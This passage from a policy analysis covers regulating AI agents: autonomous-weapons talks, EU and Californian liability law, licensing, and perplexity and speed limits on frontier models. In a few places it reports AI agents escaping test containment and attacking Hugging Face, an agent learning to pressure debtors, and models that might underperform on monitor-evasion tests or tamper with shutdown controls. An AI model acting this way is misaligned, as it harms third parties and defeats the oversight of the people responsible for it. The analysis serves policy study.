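For the next stage, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

European governments disagreed on how far to go. Austria had insisted in September on a mandate to negotiate, because another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had left open. Switzerland considered the chair's near-final draft of 3 September the minimum basis for moving forward. France could accept that draft and thought it provided enough elements for an instrument, but stressed that it was not a treaty. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and kept the consensus behind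 it. China also asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran until just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. States agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, gives the period for this work as two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

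Accounts differ on who was mainly to blame. The Guardian and Reuters emphasise Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both the United States and Russia. These accounts are compatible, since both countries opposed binding rules and Russia may have held out more firmly on the last night.

The new mandate still goes further than the old one, because states must now work on the instrument itself, while the experts had to formulate elements of one. But any party can insist that the instrument remain voluntary, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a treaty in 2028. The Guardian noted that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although a 2003 protocol covers unexploded munitions left after a war.

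Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's agreement, and they could include the ICRC's two prohibitions. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either the mine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty.

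## Liability when an autonomous system causes harm

Under liability law, a company can sell or use an agent without prior approval, but a court can make it pay compensation if the agent harms someone. The injured person does most of the checking. Liability law does not require a treaty, and it can apply even if the agent is not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

Liability should also make companies more careful. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing €50 million of damage, and a safeguard costing €200,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard reduces the expected damage by €500,000 a year, so a company that expects to pay for the damage will buy it. But a company with only €5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only €50,000 a year, which is less than the safeguard costs.

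### Fault, defect and causation

An injured person can usually bring either a fault claim or a product claim. A fault claim requires proof that someone was careless. A product claim requires proof that the product was defective, and it can succeed even if the maker took every care. Both require proof that the carelessness or defect caused the harm.

All three ideas are hard to apply to the debt-collection agent that phones customers at work. Suppose colleagues overhear a call and the customer develops medically diagnosed depression. Neither the gas company nor the developer chose to have customers called at work, so whether they were careless depends on how specifically they had to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that call, but it was quite foreseeable that an agent rewarded for collecting payments would learn to pressure people.

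When an autonomous agent makes a harmful call, a defect is hard to identify because no part is broken. The same software might have sent a polite letter the next day, so a court has to decide whether the agent should have had limits on whom it could call and where. This variability also makes causation hard to establish. To find out whether a stricter instruction would have prevented the call, an expert would have to rerun the agent many times from a saved copy of its memory, which may not exist.

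*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) attributes these problems to the fact that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, relies in AI cases on the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee harm, both of which agents weaken. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap" that arises because an AI system can cause harm but cannot itself be liable.

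Employment law deals with workers who decide how to do their jobs. An employer normally pays for harm an employee causes on the job, including during a small detour, but not when the employee goes off on private business. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this distinction, alongside strict product liability, to agents that drift from their task. It proposes that courts use the agent's logs to find where the agent departed from what the user authorised. The logs would help, but the analogy is weak when the user is excused. A victim can sue an employee when the employer isn't liable, but an agent has no money to pay damages. Product liability therefore has to cover those cases.

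### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

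A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The debt-collection agent's developer could not avoid liability merely by showing that nobody expected the workplace calls.

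Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates to a product still has control of it, so the vendor of an online agent will rarely lose control. If a hospital agent gradually learns to overlook bleeds, its manufacturer may be liable even if nobody can establish when the problem began. If the learning amounts to a substantial modification, the directive treats the result as a new product and restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims.

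The directive also makes proof easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctions in normal use. A missing log that the law required can count as such a breach.
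- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a model.

Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. They can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could matter a great deal for agents whose behaviour drifts. A manufacturer might argue that no published method exists for detecting drift in multi-agent systems. The injured person could answer that the risk of drift was well known, even if this instance of it was not. Courts will have to decide whether the defect is the general risk of drift or the specific instance.

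The directive's main limit is on the kinds of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. If an agent destroys a photographer's laptop and its files, she can claim for the laptop if she also used it privately, and for her holiday pictures, but not for a client's wedding album. Lost money, privacy breaches and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The directive therefore does not cover the refund agent that pays the wrong nine people or the recruitment agent that unfairly rejects applicants. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection of people with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear losses from the bank's AI agent.

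### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these excluded losses by making fault claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

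Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the rules to cover testing and development. This would close a gap, because the product directive does not make a manufacturer liable for something it never placed on the market or put into service. A research model that escapes from a test may fall into this gap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

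Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of agents. They may be right about prevention, but a fine under the Act does not compensate the person the agent harmed.

### California's AB 316

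In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that American law has not settled the distinction between products and services, and that agents have features of both.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, AB 316, appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Its definition of AI closely resembles the EU's, so it clearly covers agents. Trade unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

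The prohibition is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. AB 316 does not make anyone liable, so the injured person must still prove a claim, for example that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. The gas company could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent decided to phone the customer's workplace, but it could make much the same argument by saying that no careful company would have expected such a call. The EU directive goes further on this point, at least for manufacturers.

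### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

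The lawsuit has two legal bases. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The second basis is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California courts have accepted nuisance claims over lead paint, but applying the doctrine to AI experiments is new.

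In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also cited the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak defence to the charge of misleading the public, though it might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

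The state wants court orders ending the alleged practices, any profits from them surrendered, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties could reach $400,000. If each of about 700 attacking agents counted instead, they could reach $3.5 million. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than either of those amounts, though a count based on misled customers could be far higher.

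A win for California would establish that a developer can break general business or nuisance law by how it tests an unreleased model. The trial court's decision would not bind other judges, but a ruling on appeal could. A settlement might change OpenAI's practices without resolving the legal question.

Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

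### Who pays for a blackout

Suppose firm A sells an AI agent for controlling power grids in the EU in January 2028. Firm A built the agent on firm B's general-purpose model, and utility C runs it. One evening the agent shifts too much current to a neighbouring line, and 4,000 homes and several businesses lose power for six hours.

| Loss | Amount | Under the product directive | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
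| A resident falls on dark stairs and breaks a hip | €60,000 | Covered | Fault claim against A, B or C |
| Food spoils in 3,000 homes | €150,000 | Covered | Contract with the electricity supplier |
| Molten glass sets inside a factory's furnace | €2,000,000 | Excluded, professional property | Fault claim against A, B or C |
| Shops and restaurants lose an evening's takings | €400,000 | Excluded, purely financial | Contract; fault claims in some countries |
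| C's own transformer burns out | €900,000 | Excluded, professional property | C's contract with A |

The directive covers €210,000 of the €3.51 million, or about 6%.

**Firm A.** If the agent was defective, A is liable for the hip and the food without proof of carelessness. A will probably argue that even a good forecast is sometimes wrong. The resident can ask the court to order A to disclose the logs. If the agent is high-risk and A never built in the logs that the AI Act requires, the court may presume a defect. A cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the resident, but it can use one to cap its liability to C, which may then recover little for its transformer.

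**Firm B.** The model counts as a component even if A's software accesses it over the internet. If the agent is defective because the model misreads tables of line capacities, B is liable alongside A. The resident can then claim the full €60,000 from either firm, which helps if A is bankrupt. But if A forgot to give the agent the neighbouring line's capacity, B can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from A's design.

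**Utility C** did not make the agent, so it is liable mainly for its own carelessness. The factory might argue that a careful operator would not have let the agent operate switches unattended, and cite CISA's guidance as evidence. A court could consider the guidance even though it does not bind C. If C had substantially modified the agent outside A's control, perhaps by retraining it, C would itself become a manufacturer. C's carelessness would not reduce what A owes the resident, though A could try to recover part of the money from C under national law.

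Electricity is also a product under the directive, so if a surge destroys household appliances when the power returns, C may be liable for the damage even if it was not at fault. Germany's highest civil court held a network operator liable for such a surge in 2014, under the older rules.

Lost takings are the hardest to recover. In an English case from 1972, workmen cut a cable and stopped a steel factory. The Court of Appeal compensated the factory for the metal damaged in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on four more melts it could not carry out during the power cut. Other countries set different limits on such claims. Hardly anyone will sue over €50 of spoiled food, so A may never pay for it unless a consumer group brings a joint claim.

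### Why liability barely reaches the battlefield

Suppose an army's drone misidentifies a family's house abroad as a command post and attacks it. State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims about another's military operations. Courts in the army's own country may not hear the family's claim either. American law, for example, excludes claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime.

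The family could try to sue the manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act, the product directive has no military exemption, so a villager in the EU injured by a defective drone during an exercise might have a claim. For a strike in a foreign war, a court would probably apply the law of the country where the strike happened. The army, not the manufacturer, would also hold most of the logs.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must make reparation, usually to another state. A victim's family depends on its government to bring the claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million over a war that had ended almost two decades earlier. A payment that comes so late is unlikely to affect which software an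 army buys.

Command responsibility is a form of criminal liability and does not compensate victims. It applies to commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one, so a drone's mistake does not meet that requirement. Commanders remain responsible for their own decisions, and one who launches a drone knowing that it cannot tell houses from command posts may be directly guilty of a crime.

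### Harm too large to pay for

A large enough accident would put even a rich company in the same position as the one with €5 million. If an agent helped shut down a national grid for two weeks in winter, the damage might exceed the value of every company involved.

Damages cannot reverse a death or restore control over a system that people can no longer shut down. If the harm destroyed the courts or the economy, nobody could enforce a judgment. Court orders issued before the harm, such as those California seeks, are more useful than damages in such cases, but a judge can grant them only if someone has noticed the danger and can prove it.

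The directive lets member states compensate victims through special schemes when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. Such a scheme does nothing to make that company more careful.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would partly solve both problems. If the €5 million company had to carry €50 million of cover, its victims would be paid. The insurer would also have a reason to demand the €200,000 safeguard, because the safeguard would reduce expected claims by €500,000. Many countries already require insurance for cars and nuclear plants. The product directive does not require insurance, although the Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based agents, includes a model in which every agent must be insured and the insurer pays claims, then recovers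 the money from whoever was liable.

The main objection is that insurers cannot yet price the risk. They have decades of data on car crashes but very little on agents, and an update can make last year's claims a poor guide to this year's. Many customers may also rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 utilities each have a 1% chance a year of a €10 million loss. If their failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €100 million. If they all run the same model and fail together once in a century, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer owes €10 billion at once. An insurer that had collected €100 million a year for five years would be €9.5 billion short.

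Insurers might refuse cover, in which case a duty to insure would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. Or they might exclude shared failures, which would leave companies uninsured against the worst accidents.

The objection is strong against a duty to insure unlimited losses, but weaker against a fixed minimum. A €50 million minimum for agents that operate dangerous equipment would cover the injured resident's losses many times over, and insurers could share larger losses through a pool, as they do for nuclear accidents. The state or the victims would have to pay for losses above the pool's limit, so insurance cannot replace rules that apply before anyone switches the agent on when the risks are largest.

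## The main regulatory options compared

Compulsory insurance pays victims only up to a limit, so plans for preventing the worst accidents rely mostly on other tools. Governments have six broad options, and most proposals combine several of them:

- guidance and standards that interpret existing law;
- duties specific to agents, such as identifiers, registration, limited permissions and action logs;
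- licensing, with fresh approval after defined changes;
- liability backed by insurance;
- outright prohibitions;
- limits on how capable models may become, or how fast.

Governments have the least experience with agent registries, licences for frontier models, bans on self-improvement and limits on capability.

### Identifiers and registries for agents

Like a car's number plate, an agent identifier lets a stranger find out who is responsible for an agent without relying on the agent's own description of itself. The operator registers the agent and receives a certificate, a signed file that names the operator and lists what the agent may do. The agent sends with each request proof that it holds the certificate. The recipient checks the signature and asks the registry whether the certificate is still valid.

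A registry would help in the earlier example of the purchasing agent that telephones a timber supplier and might agree to pay €5,000 on a budget of €500. Before the clerk accepted, the supplier's software could check the registry and find that the agent had no authority to spend that much. The registry should probably give only a yes or no for a particular amount, because publishing the limit would show the clerk exactly how much to ask for. Even then, a clerk could find the limit by repeatedly trying different amounts.

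The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but that database lists products. One product may run as thousands of copies, each with its own operator, permissions and memory, so an agent registry would have to identify each copy. China and the United States have begun work on agent identities, but neither has a general requirement to register agents.

Registering agents under permanent identifiers requires fewer inspectors than most options, because anyone who deals with an agent can check its identifier. Websites could admit only registered agents. But criminals will not register, and a thief with an operator's secret key can pass off another agent as the operator's. When an agent starts other agents to do part of a job, those need certificates too, with permissions no wider than its own. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a permanent identifier would let shops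 and websites track a private user's agent across the internet.

A registry is little help against drift, because the entry describes the agent as it was when it was registered. If the refund agent saves a misleading note in June, its certificate from May remains valid. The listed permissions still restrict what the agent can do, but checking the certificate won't reveal that the agent's judgement has changed.

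### Licences for training and release

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans in September 2026 for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would create a federal agency to license the training and deployment of models. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Stan relies on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, so the bill's text may differ.

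A training licence would require developers to get permission before training a model. Current law in California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but not to get permission before training. Khanna's plan would apparently require permission even for a model that a company intended only for its own researchers and never planned to sell.

The hard part of licensing is deciding which later changes need a new licence. Cursor retrains its coding model about every five hours. If every version needed approval, the company might have to apply about 1,750 times a year. If only new models needed approval, an agent could rewrite its memory and tools for years under one licence. The FDA's pre-authorised change plans avoid both problems for a medical device that has a single function and a good test for it, but nobody could set a comparable pass mark for everything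 a general-purpose model does.

Licensing also protects companies that already hold licences. A 60-day wait costs an established developer some revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up that is nearly out of money. The agency would also compete with Illinois's auditors for the same few experts.

### Bans on self-improvement

Khanna's bill would also ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. As Stan describes it, the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity, so it is in effect a licensing requirement, though no one can get a licence yet. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes further and would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to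 Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim.

A ban on tampering with shutdown controls is the easiest of these options to enforce, and hardly anyone would be worse off under it. An inspector can test whether a running model can alter the server that stops it, and the company can put that server out of the model's reach.

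Recursive self-improvement is much harder to ban because people disagree about what it is. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. If a ban exempts supervised work, a company could comply by paying people to approve plans they barely read, much as an army can have an officer approve each target in 20 seconds. If the ban covers supervised work too, it would stop work that the leading companies now do every day, including some of their safety research.

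Proposed bans on weapons, such as the ICRC's on autonomous weapons that target people, are clearer about what they prohibit. The provision of Khanna's bill closest to military use would make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, but it would not cover a faulty target list.

### OpenAI's proposal and its yardstick

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents such limits as compatible with continuing to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits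 on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences for breaking the rules. The proposal does make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Afterwards, one can look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

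perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the cross-entropy loss, so loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

If a model gives the four tokens of "close the main valve" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for the weaker model. A minimum perplexity of 3 would forbid only the better model.

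Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of it. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later techniques mainly harness it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that perplexity also has an advantage over counting arithmetic operations. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't capture.

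### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

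| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's data, which show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have held back very little before 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

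Kaplan also thinks companies could evade a limit with almost no downside by adjusting training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some ordinary words a probability of zero, and one such word makes the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained for something other than predicting the next token, because it might have good reasons for doing so.

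His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Cursor's trouble with badly designed rewards is consistent with his concern.

These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. The two proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan's measurements are more relevant to loss of control but harder to make. A model might do badly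 on purpose when tested on evading monitors, and estimates of how much faster research has become depend largely on the company's own account.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that a perplexity cap could at most halve the rate of capability gains. Among the 19 open-weight reasoning models studied, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If progress elsewhere followed the same pattern, a cap would reduce two years' gains from about 27 points to 14. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The slowdown under a real cap would probably be smaller, because companies would spend more on everything the cap did not measure.

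Larsen and colleagues worry that a cap would also create an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods but couldn't use them at full scale, so progress could jump when the limit ended or if someone stole the methods. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would buy time and other measures could follow. They would prefer a version that also restricts work on new pretraining methods.

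### Limits on speed

Anthropic's chief executive would rather regulate how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider control of the pace of development.

Anthropic has begun with a shorter version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The law Amodei has in mind would require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day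 period could grow over time.

A waiting period is simpler than a perplexity limit. It needs no agreed measure of intelligence, and an evaluator with access to the company's systems can check the logs to see who used the model and for what. People could disagree about when training ended and whether a model "advances the frontier", but a court could settle such questions.

The wait may be too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a dangerous level. A wait of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Two weeks is enough for a focused investigation, but hardly enough to find a subtle fault in a model, correct it and test the correction.

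### Which option can reach which system

The same questions about each option bring out the practical differences:

| Option | Trigger | Who must act | Who can verify | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and standards | A system that existing law already covers | Mostly providers | Regulators | Slow drafting | Cannot extend the law's scope |
| Agent duties | An agent gets access to outside systems | Developer and operator | Regulators, and anyone who deals with the agent | Engineering work, loss of privacy | An authorised agent follows a bad plan |
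| Licensing | Training, release or a defined change | Developer | Licensing agency | Delay, less competition | Small changes escape approval |
| Liability and insurance | Harm | Victim, then company and insurer | Courts | Premiums and lawsuits | Loss too large, or no court will hear the claim |
| Prohibition | A defined activity | Anyone able to do it | Depends on the activity | Lost benefits | Vague definitions, token human approval |
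| Capability or speed limits | A test score or a waiting period | Frontier developers | Auditors inside the company | Slower progress | Companies game the measure or work around it |

How well each could work also depends on the system:

| Option | Civilian AI agents | Military decision systems | Self-modifying systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and standards | Useful for high-risk agents | Depends on each army's own rules | Could clarify which changes count |
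| Agent duties | Best fit | Useful, but only the army can check | Limits what a changed agent can do |
| Licensing | Excessive for most | Covers the model, not its use | Good for new models, poor for memory |
| Liability and insurance | Good for injury and damage to private property | Very weak | Covers some harm from later learning |
| Prohibition | Suits a few practices | Good for defined weapons, if states agree | Good for shutdown controls |
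| Capability or speed limits | Indirect | Indirect | Good for successor models, none for memory |

Military systems are the hardest to regulate, mostly for political reasons. An army could give its planning agents identifiers, restrict their access to targeting data and log how long an officer looked at each recommendation. These measures would work technically, but only the army would hold the logs, and neither the AI Office nor a foreign government could require the army to share them.

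Self-modification needs at least two kinds of regulation. Training a successor to a frontier model takes many people and a lot of computing power, so an agency can inspect the work and has a definite point at which to block it. An agent can save a note in a fraction of a second. This leaves its weights unchanged, so its perplexity score stays the same. Permissions enforced outside the model are better suited to controlling notes.

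For ordinary agents the choice is easier. The damage an office or grid agent can do depends mostly on what it can access, which the organisation running it decides. Licensing every agent that handles refunds would overwhelm any regulator and would most likely lead to hurried approvals.

### Neutral rules or rules for agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati would rely on standards and guidance. They want the standards to explain how an agent should manage personal data that it gathers continuously in changing settings. They also want the AI Office to address harm that arises only when agents interact. For example, two trading agents could together drive up a price even though each behaves sensibly. The EU's code of practice acknowledges this risk but doesn't explain how developers should address it.

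Guidance of this kind is the cheapest option and requires no new law, but it cannot bring a general office agent into the high-risk class if the agent's intended purpose falls outside Annex III.

A law for agents could avoid a definition that soon goes out of date by applying to any software with certain permissions, such as the ability to spend a company's money, delete its records or operate its electrical switches. Such a rule would be technology-neutral and still address the feature that makes agents risky. It would also cover fixed scripts, which seems right because a power cut does customers the same harm whether a script or an agent opened the switch.

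### Rules on models or rules on uses

Rules on models can apply before anyone deploys the model, but rules on uses match the risk more closely, since the same model may be harmless in a library and dangerous in a control room.

The main difficulty with regulating models is choosing a threshold. According to Faisal, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its other models, and the figures may not be directly comparable because the laws also count later fine-tuning. But the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, and it apparently misses many of them. This disclosure makes the EU's lower threshold of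 10²⁵, and its power to designate models below it, look wiser.

Regulators would still need rules on uses even if thresholds improved. A mediocre model with access to a payment system can empty an account, and no test of frontier capability would identify it as a risk.

### National practice or a treaty

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Khanna's bill would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements with other countries, alongside export controls. Amodei also wants co-ordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls. OpenAI plans a voluntary effort among companies, with or without government support, and backs compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop.

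How much a country needs a treaty depends on who gains if it acts alone. If Germany requires an engineer's approval before an agent disconnects a substation, German homes are safer whatever other countries do. But a country that caps the capability of its own models gives up the benefits of stronger models while its rivals keep developing them. An army that gives up autonomous weapons alone is at an even greater disadvantage. Countries can therefore regulate infrastructure before they agree on a treaty, and others can learn from their experience. Purely national limits on model capability or autonomous weapons are hard to sustain.

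Compliance with treaties is hard to verify. Autonomous weapons often differ from permitted ones only in their software, and states won't readily let foreign inspectors read it. Verifying a cap on perplexity would require inspectors to examine the training data and methods of their own countries' competitors.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Anyone can copy them, run them without an internet connection and retrain them to remove the safeguards. A kill switch on the developer's servers cannot stop these copies, and the developer will not see the logs it would need to report an incident.

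Regulating open-weight models can be worthwhile, but it is much harder under some options than others. Outsiders can examine open models more easily than closed ones. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open models without asking any developer for permission, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Claude. A regulator could therefore verify a capability limit for open models quite easily. It could do little about a breach after publication, so the limit would have to apply before release. The limit also would not bind a foreign developer with no business in the country.

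Downloadable models barely weaken rules on uses, because a utility has the same duties whether its agent runs on a downloaded model or a rented one. These rules don't reach people who hide, such as criminals and some armed groups, but those people would ignore a registry too. Securing the systems they might attack is better protection against them.

### The case against new regulation

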